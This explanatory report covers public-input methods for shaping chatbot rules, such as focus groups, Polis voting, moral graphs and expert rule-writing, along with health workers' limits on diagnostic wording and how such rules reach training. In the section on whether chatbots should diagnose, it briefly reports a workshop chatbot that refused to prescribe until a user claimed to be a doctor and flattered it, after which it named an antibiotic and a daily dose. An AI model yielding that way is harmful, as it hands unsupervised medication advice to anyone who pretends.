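*STELA* (Bergman, Marchal and colleagues, 2024) describes an early test of the first method at Google DeepMind. Between December 2022 and March 2023, the researchers held eight online focus groups with 44 people in the United States. They ran two sessions for each of four communities: women (12 participants), Latina/o/x people (9), African Americans (11) and Southeast Asians (12).

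Experts on hateful speech listed themes that concerned each community. The researchers then used one chatbot to provoke answers on those themes from another, and kept the answers that were neither clearly acceptable nor clearly toxic. Participants rated six to nine exchanges for appropriateness, discussed them for 90 minutes and rated them again.

In one exchange, a user from rural Southeast Asia asked about a scholarship for a doctorate. The chatbot ruled the user out because, after five years as a software engineer, they were "no longer considered underprivileged". A participant said the chatbot should have admitted that it couldn't tell and pointed the user to someone who could. Participants in other sessions also objected to chatbots guessing about users, so the researchers merged these objections into one rule that a chatbot should not assume anything about users that they have not stated.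 Two researchers drew up 38 rules in this way from notes and transcripts. Outside experts checked that the rules were faithful to the discussions, but the participants neither wrote nor approved them.

Bergman and colleagues then compared the rules with those developers had written for Anthropic's Claude, DeepMind's Sparrow and Meta's Llama 2. The table shows the share of each set that concerned each topic. Some rules count under more than one topic.

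| Topic | STELA | Claude | Sparrow | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding harm | 11% | 30% | 38% | 73% |
| Impartiality | 21% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| Helpfulness | 19% | 5% | 17% | 7% |
| Humility | 13% | 5% | 4% | 0% |
| Factual accuracy | 11% | 2% | 8% | 7% |
| Human rights | 0% | 11% | 0% | 13% |

The researchers had removed the most toxic answers, so participants had less reason to mention harm, and their saying little about it does not show that they cared less than developers did. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in two larger datasets. People who explained why they preferred one answer to another mostly wrote about directness and helpfulness, while people asked in general how AI should behave raised safety and fairness much more often. A rule that the model already follows rarely comes up when people discuss its answers.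 Developers should therefore ask both questions, and should not drop a safety rule just because no focus group mentioned it.

The four communities also differed from each other. Women's sessions produced the most rules about consideration, such as including people of different abilities and body types, whereas the Latina/o/x sessions produced none. African American participants put the most weight on helpfulness and humility, Southeast Asian participants on helpfulness, and Latina/o/x participants on helpfulness and impartiality. Some rules came from only one community. For example, Latina/o/x participants wanted chatbots to avoid the term "illegal aliens", and African American participants did not want them to infer race from skin colour. All four communities wanted reliable sources and no stereotypes. But each community discussed different exchanges and produced few rules, so it is hard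 to tell how much the exchanges, rather than the communities themselves, explain the differences.

### Voting on principles

A vote can reach many more people. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), an organisation that works on public input into AI, asked 1,002 US adults what principles a chatbot should follow. The sample was representative by age, gender, income and region, but it excluded people unfamiliar with generative AI, and the researchers could not balance it by race.

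Participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own. They cast 38,252 votes and submitted 1,127 statements. The researchers cut these to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense, abuse and requests that a constitution could not fulfil, such as reporting crimes.

To stop a large faction from outvoting a small one, Polis sorts people into groups that vote alike. There were two such groups in this experiment. The researchers scored each statement by multiplying the groups' estimated levels of agreement:

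group-aware consensus = share agreeing in group A × share agreeing in group B

Suppose 95% of a group of 700 support a principle but only 40% of a group of 300 do. The principle would win an ordinary vote with almost 79%, yet its score is only 0.38. The cut-off in the experiment was 0.723, which takes about 85% support in both groups. The researchers set it by accepting the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own set. Another project should not copy this cut-off, because the score falls as the number of groups rises. Support of 85% in every group gives 0.72 with two groups but 0.44 with five.

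*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this process still involves a kind of majority rule. The score addresses that objection only for groups large enough for Polis to identify from their votes. If 20 of 1,000 participants were women journalists, Polis would probably place them in a larger group, and a principle that only they opposed could pass easily.

The researchers turned the chosen statements into instructions such as "Choose the response that is most respectful". They used these as a constitution, a set of written principles that a language model uses in place of human raters to compare answers during training. They then trained two versions of one model that differed only in whether they used the public's constitution or Anthropic's. The researchers estimated that the two constitutions shared about half their ideas. The public's version put more weight on impartiality and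 on access for disabled people.

The models did almost equally well on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics, and raters found no significant difference in helpfulness. The public's model showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test, and the difference was comparatively large for disability. Raters also saw a barely significant difference in safety, but the paper calls that score "harmfulness" in one place and "harmlessness" in another, so it is unclear which model they thought was safer. When someone asked whether the moon landing was fake, the public's model explained why it was real, while the other declined to answer.

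The experiment shows that the public's constitution changed the model, but the researchers had no direct measure of whether the model followed each principle. *C3AI* (2025) noted that this question was still open. Some principles would be hard to test, such as the one that told the model to choose the response with "the most good qualities". The constitution also did not rank its principles, so the model had to resolve conflicts between them. Huang and colleagues suggest showing future participants examples of model behaviour and letting them deliberate.

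CIP's *Community Models* describes how the organisation next replaced the national sample with small communities and built an open-source tool that any group can use to write its own constitution. For each question, the model now consults the constitution, drafts an answer, checks the draft against the principles and revises it. Because the constitution is applied at this stage rather than through training, a group can change its rules without retraining the model.

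The partners included Sri Lankan journalists, Nigerian digital influencers and the Second Life Project, a community of people returning to society after long prison terms. The journalists wanted explanations of technology policy in Sinhala, Tamil and English. The Second Life Project wanted its chatbot to always recommend seeking legal counsel before contacting a parole officer.

All three communities finished their constitutions and deployed the resulting chatbots, but CIP reports that members often made little use of them. Someone who wants a different answer from a personal chatbot can usually ask for one. CIP concluded that collective rules are more useful for systems that people cannot adjust individually, such as a hospital's triage software, and that groups should start from specific failures of existing models instead of abstract values. On this reasoning, the journalists' network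 should prioritize the platform's abuse classifier over a private chatbot for its members.

### Interviewing people about values

Two people who vote for an "honest" chatbot may want different things from it. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) had a chatbot interview 500 Americans to find out what people mean by such words. They call the method Moral Graph Elicitation.

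Each participant chose one of three questions that a user might ask, such as what a Christian girl considering an abortion should do. If participants replied with a slogan, the interviewer asked about choices they had made themselves and what they had focused on. The interviewer then wrote a "values card", which participants could edit. One interview produced the criterion "Can I help find actions the person can take that affirm their autonomy?" This gives a model more guidance than the word "freedom".

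A language model then wrote stories in which someone moved from one value to another, and participants judged whether the person had become wiser. Where most agreed, the researchers drew an arrow to the wiser value. The resulting network, or moral graph, had 85 values and 100 arrows. The researchers ranked the values with PageRank, which gives an arrow more weight if it comes from a highly ranked value.

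This ranking is meant to let relevant experience count without anyone appointing experts. In the abortion case, the researchers found 60 conversations with women who had had or considered an abortion. The value these women expressed most often, "Informed Autonomy", rose to the top as more votes came in. This is encouraging, but it is only one value, which appeared in just 22% of those conversations.

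Klingefjord and colleagues also ran two Polis votes for comparison, and their own method scored higher on every question about legitimacy. Of the interview participants, 89% thought their value had ended up in a fair position. However, the language model wrote each story to make the change look like a plausible gain in wisdom, so participants may have responded to a persuasive story as much as to the value, a possibility the researchers acknowledge. They did not train a model on the graph in this study, so it is also unclear whether people would prefer such a model's answers.

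### Separating aims from rules

People can agree about what matters and still be wrong about what will help. In *Chain of Alignment*, Konya, Ovadya and colleagues (2024) give the example of someone choosing between possible answers to a person in a health crisis. Her choice reflects both a wish for the person to survive and a prediction about which answer will help. Konya and colleagues therefore let the public set the objectives and asked experts to write rules that would achieve them.

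In a trial on mental health questions, about 300 Americans discussed which outcomes a chatbot should bring about or avoid and which values it should respect. GPT-4 condensed their statements into objectives, seven mental health experts revised the wording, and another 300 or so members of the public voted. An objective passed if it had more than 75% support overall and more than 66% in every demographic group the researchers examined. Because the group threshold applies to the least supportive group's figure, not to all the groups' figures multiplied together, an objective passes as easily with five equally supportive groups as with two.

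The experts then wrote 9 to 27 rules for each of three levels of risk. One objective for high-risk conversations was for the user to avoid impulsive actions. A matching rule prohibited the chatbot from giving unsolicited advice on personal decisions, such as "You should just break up with your partner." The experts also judged whether each rule would help or hinder each objective.

Support for the final sets of objectives was between 96% and 98%. But few people would object to an aim such as helping users understand the issue better, and the more disputable choices were in the rules, which the public did not vote on. Konya and colleagues also had a language model score 65 answers against the rules. The scores correlated strongly (0.84) with the experts' judgements of whether the answers served the objectives. This supports using the rules to measure expert opinion, but the study did not test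 whether the answers helped anyone.

The rules that experts personally supported at first were, if anything, slightly less useful for judging the answers. Experts' assessments of whether a rule would serve the objectives were a somewhat better guide. The correlations were weak, but they favour asking experts whether a rule would serve the objectives rather than whether they support it.

Konya and colleagues chose their experts beforehand for Chain of Alignment, while Klingefjord and colleagues, who developed Moral Graph Elicitation, argue that choosing experts in advance prevents new expertise from being recognised. The journalists' network could use both methods. Interviews might bring out what a freelancer with no credentials learned from being stalked. But a vote on which value is wiser cannot establish whether telling the school makes a child safer, because that depends on evidence.

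### Public input at OpenAI

In early 2025 OpenAI reported pilot studies in which around 1,000 people reviewed its models' behaviour and proposed rules. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a larger exercise that August, in which about 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts. For each prompt they ranked four answers, explained their ranking, scored criteria that OpenAI had written and added their own. Participants had to be able to read English.

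OpenAI had a model rank the same answers according to its Model Spec, and the participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The model had already been trained on human preference data, which probably influenced how it applied the rules, so the 80% is an imperfect measure of public support for the Spec.

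OpenAI then looked for changes to the Spec that would reduce the disagreements. It had a model propose and test changes automatically, and separately had a researcher read the responses and draft changes. The researcher noticed that participants would want a chatbot to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, a preference the model had missed. OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some proposals, deferred others and rejected the rest. The company did not ask participants whether the final wording matched what they had meant. It also said that changes to its highest-level rules were less likely to succeed.

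OpenAI published the participants' responses. In 2026, its *Our approach to the Model Spec* said the company was still investing in collective alignment.

### Who has the last word

Suppose the journalists' network wants the chatbot to urge every journalist to call the police whenever a hostile stranger mentions her family. A stalking researcher warns that constant alarms could lead people to ignore the serious ones. A lawyer says the rule might break the law in one country. Migrant reporters object because contact with the police could endanger them. The developer's policy also forbids pressing users to take a particular step.

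The network can argue that its members have to live with the answers. They may also know things that outside experts don't. According to CIP, standard advice often puts formerly incarcerated people at risk, partly because therapists employed by parole departments can tell parole agents what they hear. An expert panel with no formerly incarcerated members could easily recommend confiding in one of those therapists.

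But a journalist who has received threats does not necessarily know how often threats lead to violence. If the network's rule would leave more people in danger, following it would defeat the network's purpose, so the stalking researcher should be able to block it if she has evidence of that danger. The evidence does not entitle her to choose a different purpose. She can estimate how many needless alarms the rule would cause for each attack it prevented, but she has no special authority to decide how many alarms are worth one prevented attack, because that is a question of values.

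The law binds the developer whatever the network decides, and it can protect people who had no part in the discussion, such as a wrongly reported sender. Bergman and colleagues had reviewers check STELA's rules against the law and human rights, and consultations with experts revealed some conflicts. They left the review's suggestions out of the published rules to keep the rules faithful to the participants' views. This was right for research, but a developer would have to resolve the conflicts before release. Laws can also be unjust. If a government required chatbots to reveal journalists' sources, the network could not authorise the developer to break the law, but it could demand that the developer keep the chatbot out of that country.

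The migrant reporters have as good a claim as the network, because the same rule would affect them. A chatbot can often accommodate both groups by presenting the police as one option among several. Klingefjord and colleagues suggest separate models, or a vote, for conflicts that no shared value can resolve. Separate models don't help when a single decision affects everyone, as when a platform deletes a message. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI's 2026 Model Spec added a default on following relevant social norms, but such a default doesn't settle whose norms should count when communities disagree.

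The developer is accountable for the product and can see patterns across millions of conversations. When OpenAI reviewed its participants' preferences, it also considered whether looser rules could enable mass manipulation, which nobody could detect by ranking a few answers. This is a good reason to let a developer delay a rule, but not to let it judge every dispute, since it also has a commercial interest in the result. The developer's values also have no special authority. *Desired behaviors* quotes Anthropic researchers who chose "helpful, honest, and harmless" as criteria partly because the words were "simple and memorable".

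None of these claimants should decide everything. The table gives a workable division.

| Question | Who decides | Limit on their power |
|---|---|---|
| What should the answer achieve, and in what tone? | The affected community | It cannot require anything illegal or shift serious harm onto others. |
| Are the facts right, and will the rule achieve the aim? | People with relevant evidence, such as health workers who set limits on diagnostic wording | They must show their evidence and cannot replace the aim. |
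| Is the rule lawful? | A lawyer independent of the product team, subject to the courts | The lawyer must identify the law and propose the smallest change that complies. |
| What happens when communities disagree, or the developer objects? | A body named in the mandate | It must hear everyone affected and publish its reasons. |

The network and other affected communities should choose most of this body's members, though the developer can have a seat. The mandate should set a deadline for decisions and a temporary rule that applies until then, normally whichever option is easiest to reverse. It should also let anyone reopen a decision with new evidence. The body would hear only disputes that the parties had failed to settle themselves, to keep the work manageable.

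In the example, the body could keep the network's aim that no journalist should have to deal with a threat alone, but reject the automatic call to the police. The chatbot would tell the journalist that the message may be a veiled threat, advise her to keep it, and explain whom she could contact, including the police. It would also mention that contacting the police carries risks for some people.

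None of the projects in this section had such a body, so there is no direct evidence that it would work. Its authority would depend on a contract obliging the developer to follow its decisions as far as the law allows. If the developer keeps the right to overrule it, the mandate should describe the body as advisory.

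## Health workers setting limits on diagnostic wording

A man tells a health chatbot that he has been coughing for three weeks and asks what is wrong. The chatbot could reply "You have tuberculosis," "This can be a sign of tuberculosis" or "Go to the clinic for a test." Unlike the journalists, who needed a stalking researcher to tell them how often threats lead to violence, health workers bring their own expert knowledge to a review. They know what a long cough can mean, what the local clinic can do about it and how patients react to bad news.

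### What the wording changes

Only the first reply states what disease the man has. Nobody can know that from a message, because a long cough has many causes and confirming tuberculosis takes a test. The second reply is true whether or not he has the disease, and the third makes no claim about whether he has it.

Simply naming a disease can also do harm. *Towards culturally-appropriate conversational AI for health in the majority world* (Peters, Espinoza and colleagues, 2025) describes eight workshops on health conversations, held in 2024 with 108 Latin Americans in Peru, Argentina and the United Kingdom. A participant in the Peruvian highlands said that "just hearing the word HIV" brings discrimination and family prejudice. Another thought discrimination might keep a sick woman from getting a job. Tuberculosis carries a stigma in many places too. If the man shares his phone with his family,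 he may prefer the reply that mentions only a clinic and a test, but it gives him no reason to hurry or to protect the people he lives with.

Limits on wording also depend on a health worker's scope of practice, the tasks that the law and the worker's training allow. *Designing Trust*, a guide from the global health organisation PATH, explains that nurses and midwives in Kenya's smallest health facilities have to diagnose patients, prescribe treatment and refer those who need a specialist. In Nigeria, community health extension workers sort patients by urgency, provide preventive care and refer complex cases. "Tuberculosis is likely, so order a sputum test" could be appropriate in a tool for the Kenyan nurse but not in one for the public. Health workers who set a limit on wording therefore have to state who will read the answer.

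What the man does next matters most. If he is told "You have tuberculosis", he might go to the clinic, or he might buy the wrong antibiotics at a pharmacy. A good answer probably needs to say both "This can be a sign of tuberculosis" and "Go to the clinic for a test", since the first doesn't tell him what to do and the second doesn't tell him why.

### A constructed example

In this invented review, a chatbot serves the public in a district where tuberculosis is common and the clinic offers free testing. Two nurses, a doctor, a community health worker and a woman who has recovered from tuberculosis read four answers to a man's question.

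| Answer | Reviewers' comments |
|---|---|
| "You have tuberculosis. You will need six months of treatment." | Nobody can know this without a test. He may panic, or hide it from his family. |
| "A cough can have many causes. Please consult a health professional." | True, but it would suit a two-day cough equally well. He has no reason to go now. |
| "This is probably bronchitis. Rest and drink warm fluids." | It sounds kinder than the first answer but is also a diagnosis. If he has tuberculosis, it is the most dangerous of the four. |
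| "A cough that lasts three weeks can be a sign of tuberculosis. Go to the clinic for a test." | The best of the four, but he may read "can be" as "is". Add that other causes are common, that the test is free and how soon to go. |

The doctor's first draft of a limit is "Do not diagnose." The nurses point out that a developer could read this as a ban on naming any disease, which would leave only the second answer. The group agrees on a longer version:

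"Do not tell users that they have a disease, or that they do not have one. You may name a disease as a possibility if their symptoms fit it. If you do, say in the same answer which test would help to settle the question, where to get it and how soon."

The community health worker then tries the limit on a harder message, in which the man adds that he is coughing up a lot of blood and struggling to breathe. Under the new rule, the chatbot could spend several sentences on possible diseases before it told him to get help. The group therefore adds an exception:

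"If the user reports heavy bleeding, trouble breathing or confusion, the first sentence must tell them to get emergency care now. Do not discuss possible diseases or ask questions first."

With this exception, the chatbot can be certain about the urgency while remaining uncertain about the disease.

The group's one remaining disagreement is whether to use the word "tuberculosis". A nurse wants to leave it out because many families share a phone. The woman who recovered from the disease replies that she lost two months because nobody said the word to her. Medical training cannot settle this, so the group keeps the word for now and plans to ask ten other former patients. It records its decisions in a log.

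| Phrasing | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "You have tuberculosis." | Rejected | Claims certainty without a test. |
| "It's nothing to worry about." | Rejected | Ruling out a disease is also a diagnosis. |
| "It could be many things." | Rejected on its own | Gives no next step. |
| "This can be a sign of tuberculosis, but other causes are common. The clinic can test you for free. Please go this week." | Accepted, 4 to 1, for coughs of two weeks or more | One nurse objects to naming the disease on a shared phone. Review after asking former patients. |
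| "Get emergency care now." | Accepted for listed danger signs only | If it appears too often, people will ignore it. |

The group's reasons are as important as its decisions, because a developer who saw only that the group had rejected "You have tuberculosis" might conclude that it objected to naming the disease rather than to stating the diagnosis as certain.

### What health workers have controlled in practice

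In published projects, health workers have usually influenced something other than the words a patient reads. In *NLP for Maternal Healthcare*, Antoniak, Naik and colleagues (2023) built a session around a chatbot demonstration at a day-long workshop with 39 participants. They also surveyed 30 health workers and 30 birthing people about their values, needs and views of such tools. From the results, they wrote nine principles under three themes: recognising context, measuring outcomes broadly, and asking who and what is valued. The health workers' opinions informed this guidance, but it was not binding on any particular model.

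Kenyan nurses working with PATH chose the questions put to language models, but other clinicians decided what a good answer was. A group of 145 nurses described cases from their own work and wrote the questions they would have wanted answered at the time. *Using human-centered design to shape locally relevant AI in health care* (Wanjiru and Newton, 2025) gives the example of a nurse working alone who has to decide which laboratory test to order. Another 51 clinicians and five existing language models answered 5,107 of the nurses' scenarios, and three panels of two experts rated the models' answers to 500 of them. The project tested models and did not train one, although Wanjiru and Newton write that the scenarios "teach" a model to think like a Kenyan expert.

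ASHABot, a WhatsApp chatbot in the Indian state of Rajasthan, let health workers write some of the answers. *ASHABot* (Ramjee, Chhokar and colleagues, 2024) reports a test with 20 ASHAs, volunteer community health workers with three to four weeks of initial training, and 15 of the nurse-midwives who supervise ASHAs. The bot answered from a collection of documents that doctors had curated. If it found no answer there, it replied "I don't know" and sent the question to several nurse-midwives. It needed at least three relevant replies to produce a consensus answer, and doctors had to approve any addition to the collection.

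Over 107 days, the bot could not answer 264 clinical questions, and the nurse-midwives reached consensus on only 19 of them. These answers took more than two days on average, and by then the ASHAs had usually found the information elsewhere. Nurse-midwives complained of extra work without reward, and some feared blame. One did not answer a question about how long pregnant women can safely walk, because the answer depends on the pregnancy and a wrong one could be dangerous. The nurse-midwives had no control over the bot's own answers, which covered about 84% of clinical questions.

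Doctors who edit an AI model's drafts can change every word, but only in one answer at a time. In *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025), nine surgeons at an Indian eye hospital answered 144 questions about cataract surgery. They wrote some answers from scratch, edited the model's drafts of others, and revised the rest by giving the model instructions. The surgeons shortened the drafts and replaced cautious wording with definite advice. One said that a patient who asks about swimming should be told no, not for the first month. They almost always deleted closing lines such as "consult your doctor". They also corrected confident mistakes, such as the claim that no needle goes into the eye during surgery.

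Surgeons can reasonably delete "consult your doctor" when answering their own patients. But a man who asks a public chatbot about his cough may have no doctor, so he needs a more specific referral. Developers who copied the surgeons' edits into that chatbot could easily remove the referral he needs.

The surgeons also left most drafts alone. They changed 34 of the 144 drafts they could edit directly and 51 of the 144 they could revise by instruction. One surgeon kept a draft's advice to wait a week before washing hair, although he would have told his patients two weeks, because it was "not completely wrong". A right to edit can therefore give less control than it seems to. Other surgeons in the study did rate the answers based on drafts as more accurate, more complete and less harmful than those written from scratch. No patients took part, and nobody trained a model on the edits. Another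 surgeon might also have edited the drafts quite differently, since *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (2026) reports that clinicians' preferences for replies to patients vary significantly.

MATRI, a WhatsApp chatbot for maternal health in India, comes closest to the constructed example because experts set its limits in advance. *MATRI* (Jha, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes the chatbot as "explicitly non-diagnostic", meaning that it gives no diagnoses, prescriptions or individual treatment plans. When it detects certain danger signs, it sends a fixed reply written by experts. For other questions, a language model writes the answer under instructions to rely on approved guidelines, avoid doses and admit uncertainty. Clinicians helped write the criteria for judging these answers.

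The researchers tested the emergency rule on 150 invented patients, with messages in English, Hindi and Assamese. In 270 of the 450 tests the patient needed care that day or immediately, and the system missed 31 of these cases. It also raised a false alarm in 24 of the other 180. It recognised 97% of immediate emergencies and 80% of cases that needed care the same day. Most of the alarms came from a second check, after the model had drafted an answer, so a check of the user's message alone would have missed many patients.

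A service can also have staff, rather than software, respond to emergencies. IDRC, a Canadian research funder, describes a Kenyan service run by Jacaranda Health in which about 7% of messages contain danger signs and lead to a call from one of 13 staff members, including nurses. This avoids having to word an automatic reply, but it requires enough staff to make the calls.

### Have such limits entered training?

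MATRI's limits work through its instructions and emergency rules, so the underlying language model was not trained on them. There appears to be no published case of developers training an answering model on limits that health workers wrote for diagnostic wording.

In the closest experiment, reported in *Actionable Feedback* (2026), researchers simulated clinicians' corrections to summaries of hospital stays and fine-tuned three small language models on the corrected versions. Training on all the edits made the models' summaries less faithful to the patients' earlier notes. When the researchers first filtered out edits that a model could not usefully learn from, the summaries stayed mostly faithful. This is probably because clinicians add things they know that are not in the notes, and a model trained on such additions learns to add unsupported facts of its own. Edits about diagnosis could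 cause the same problem. If a doctor changes "this can be a sign of tuberculosis" to "you have tuberculosis" after seeing a test result, a model trained on that edit without the result will learn to be overconfident.

Other projects brought health workers in after training. *Evaluating Fine-Tuned and Base Language Models in Maternal and Vaccination Healthcare* (2026) describes two Nigerian models that developers fine-tuned on public health guidance and anonymised chatbot conversations. Nigerian doctors then judged the answers without knowing which model had written them. The South African government's MomConnect service receives so many questions from pregnant women and new mothers that staff need to find the urgent ones quickly. IDinsight's *Enhancing Maternal Healthcare* describes work on a model that would flag them. Such a model could learn an emergency exception from examples, but it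 would only sort the questions, not write the replies.

The lack of a tested method matters because health chatbots already operate at a large scale. *Building Maternal Health LLMs for Low-Resource Settings* reports that UlizaMama, an adapted model in Kenya, answers more than 12,000 maternal health questions a day. At that volume, misleading wording in 1% of answers would affect about 120 answers a day.

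### P&P Care

P&P Care is a Chinese primary care chatbot that gives possible diagnoses. Patients and health workers took part throughout its design. *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the researchers' work with 12 patients, eight caregivers and 16 community health workers from Beijing. To reduce the researchers' dominance, patients and health workers took the role of designers, while researchers tried to use chatbots as if they were patients who had difficulty reading.

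| Phase | What participants did | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding the context (September–October 2024) | They tried three existing health chatbots and described where they got stuck. | Many did not know how to begin or correct the chatbot. The team planned short lessons as well as a simpler chatbot. |
| Creating prototypes | They helped design how the chatbot asks about symptoms, and 34 of the 36 wanted to choose the order of the lessons. | The team made videos of up to 30 seconds on tasks such as starting and ending a consultation. |
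| Testing and refining | They helped define how to score a consultation, adding conciseness and suitable length. | Five experts and two laypeople scored consultations with simulated patients. A score below 4 out of 5 led to changes in the chatbot's instructions. |
| Piloting and adapting (November 2024–February 2025) | Twenty patients in Beijing and 50 in ten other provinces tried it. | Twelve of the Beijing patients preferred voice, so the team added speech recognition. Only four of ten in mountainous areas finished a consultation, so engineers adapted it to poor connections. |

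After questioning the user, the P&P Care chatbot gives one to three possible diagnoses, each with evidence for or against it. It also recommends one to three examinations or tests and explains why. Li and colleagues do not attribute this format to the health workers, although health workers and patients helped test the chatbot for harmful advice and hard-to-understand language. P&P Care is therefore a good example of health workers shaping a consultation, but weaker evidence that they set the limits on diagnosis. The researchers developed the chatbot mainly by refining its instructions. They also mention training it on human feedback, but do not say whose.

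In March 2025, they randomly assigned 2,202 people in 11 provinces to have a consultation with or without taking the lessons first, and analysed the results for 2,113. Assessors who did not know who had taken the lessons read the conversations and scored how well each person understood their own health needs. The average score was 2.95 out of 5 with the lessons and 2.34 without. People's ratings of their own awareness hardly differed, at 3.79 with the lessons and 3.72 without.

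Everyone in the trial used the same co-designed chatbot, so the difference shows the effect of the lessons, not of co-design. To test co-design, the researchers would have needed a second chatbot made without the community's help. The community also helped design the lessons, but the trial compared them with no lessons rather than with lessons that experts had written alone.

Clinicians also rated diagnosis higher in the P&P Care consultations than in 110 recorded clinic visits. Consultations in the group that took the lessons scored 4.13, against 2.86 for the clinic visits. This comparison was not randomised, and the clinic conversations were easy to recognise. In 39% of the clinic visits, the clinician also examined the patient, which a transcript captures poorly. Clinicians based their ratings on reading the conversations, so the ratings don't measure how often later tests confirmed the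 chatbot's diagnoses.

### Should a chatbot diagnose?

Of the 1,724 people in the trial who found the P&P Care chatbot more useful than their usual primary care, 1,177 (68%) said they valued its initial diagnoses, the most common choice. About half chose better communication with doctors. People could evidently choose several features, so the 68% did not necessarily value diagnosis most. The figure also leaves out people who did not prefer the chatbot, and everyone in the trial had either needed a consultation or been willing to try one with AI.

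Some participants in Peters and colleagues' workshops took the opposite view. A professional in Córdoba, Argentina, said of the chatbot that diagnosing and prescribing is "not its role," and added, "That's what the doctor is for." The study did not count how many people agreed, so support for this view cannot be compared with the 68%. A citizen in Huancayo, Peru, did want the chatbot to say where to get care and "what tests you should do to be sure what illness you have".

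These views can largely be reconciled. An "initial diagnosis" from P&P Care is a short list of possibilities with evidence. The limit in the constructed example would mostly allow such a list, and it would give the citizen in Huancayo what they asked for. The remaining dispute is about how far a chatbot should go in saying which possibility is most likely.

False certainty is especially dangerous when people trust the chatbot more than the staff around them. ASHAs told Ramjee and colleagues that they would be more inclined to believe ASHABot than their nurse-midwife if the two disagreed, partly because the bot had announced its partnership with the state health ministry. One ASHA showed the bot's answer to two women who feared that a contraceptive injection would make them infertile, and both came for the injection the next morning. The reassurance was correct, but a confident mistake might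 have been just as persuasive. ASHAs also trusted the bot because it admitted when it did not know, which suggests that careful wording need not make a chatbot less credible.

A disclaimer does little to prevent false certainty. The chatbot in the Latin American workshops ended every answer with advice to see a doctor and at first refused to prescribe. After a participant in Córdoba told the chatbot they were a doctor and flattered it, it named an antibiotic and a daily dose.

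Vague answers can also do harm, because people may put off getting care. Suppose 1,000 people ask about a three-week cough and 50 of them have tuberculosis. If a vague answer leads half of them to get tested, and the test makes no mistakes, testing finds 25 cases. If a clear answer leads 80% to get tested, testing finds 40 cases, but 285 more people without the disease are tested too. The numbers are invented, but health workers could replace them with local ones and judge whether the clinic could handle the extra tests. If it could not, telling everyone to come this week might delay care for the people who need it most.

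Health workers have good reasons for caution. They meet the patients whom a wrong diagnosis has frightened or falsely reassured, and they may be held responsible for the mistake. But a rule that reserves diagnosis for doctors also protects doctors' income and status, and it does the most harm to people who cannot see a doctor. Participants in the Latin American workshops described clinics that were too far away or had no appointments. One professional in Huancayo did not want a chatbot to make doctors, nurses and technicians harder to reach. Keeping these workers within reach protects both patients and jobs, so it would be unfair to dismiss the concern as self-interest.

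In the other cases, professionals did not always choose the cautious option, and when they did, it was not always for the patient's sake. The eye surgeons made answers more definite and deleted referrals to doctors. Some nurse-midwives in Rajasthan ignored questions because they feared being judged for not knowing the answer, which left the ASHAs without help. Developers have their own interests too, since disclaimers may reduce their legal risk and confident diagnoses may attract users.

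Examining a limit's effects is more useful than guessing why someone set it. Health workers should state what harm each limit prevents and what evidence they have. How much to tell a patient is a question of values, so, as with the journalists' chatbot, the experts should not settle it alone. A professional in Córdoba said that some patients want to know everything, while others say "don't tell me anything, just tell me what to do". A chatbot could ask which kind of answer the user wants, except in an emergency. If the nurse still wants to remove the word "tuberculosis", the clinic could try versions with and without it and count how many people come for a test after seeing each.

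## Turning community decisions into a training signal

The health workers' limit on diagnostic wording and the journalists' rule about the police are written in a document, but they don't affect a chatbot until a developer adds them to its instructions or trains it on data made from them. Either step can greatly weaken a decision, even if nobody changes the published text.

### Five routes to the model

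Suppose the journalists' rule requires the chatbot to present the police as one of several options and to mention that contacting them is risky for some people. The table compares five ways to get the chatbot to follow this rule.

| Route | Data it needs | How strongly it binds | Who could quietly alter it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in the prompt | The rule, perhaps with a few examples | Weakly: other instructions can crowd it out, and training can override it | Anyone who can edit the hidden instructions |
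| Fine-tuning on answers | Many answers that members wrote or edited | Fairly strongly on similar questions, unpredictably on others | Staff who select or edit the answers, or later train the model on something else |
| Preference pairs | Usually thousands of choices between two answers | Moderately: it makes some answers likelier but forbids none | Staff who choose, drop or weight the pairs |
| Rubric rewards | Criteria, practice questions and a judge | Strongly for a hard limit, weakly if other points can make up for a breach | Whoever sets the weights or instructs the judge |
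| Written principles applied by another model | A short list of principles and practice questions | Only as strongly as that model's reading of them | Whoever rewords the principles or replaces that model |

Writing a community's decisions into a prompt is the quickest way to apply them, and the easiest to inspect if the developer publishes the prompt. But the same prompt can produce different behaviour after the developer replaces the model.

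Edited answers can convey a tone that is hard to put into a rule. The model also learns whatever else the answers have in common, so if the journalists' examples all happen to be short, it will learn to give short answers.

A preference pair leaves out the reason for a choice, so a model can learn the wrong lesson from it. Bell and colleagues give the example of a user who tells a chatbot, "I have a flurk in my glooben!" Both answers asked what this meant, and the annotator preferred the longer one. A model might learn to favor longer answers, but the annotator's written reason was that the shorter answer sounded dismissive.

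Someone has to decide how much each criterion in a rubric counts. In the mental health trial by Konya and colleagues, a rule's weight was the share of experts who thought it would help achieve the public's objectives minus the share who thought it would hurt. The weights ranged from 0.13 to 0.65 and averaged 0.35. A language model scored each answer on each rule, from −1 (breaks it) to 1 (follows it), and the final score was the weighted average of these scores. An answer that broke a rule with a weight of 0.65 but followed two rules of average weight would score slightly above zero.

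Written principles need the least data from people, as the experiment with Anthropic's public constitution showed, but their weak point is the wording. Bell and colleagues had a language model turn people's reasons into principles, group similar ones and summarise each group. Summarising could easily reduce "mention that contacting the police is risky for some people" to "mention risks", so the community should approve the final text as well as the discussion behind it.

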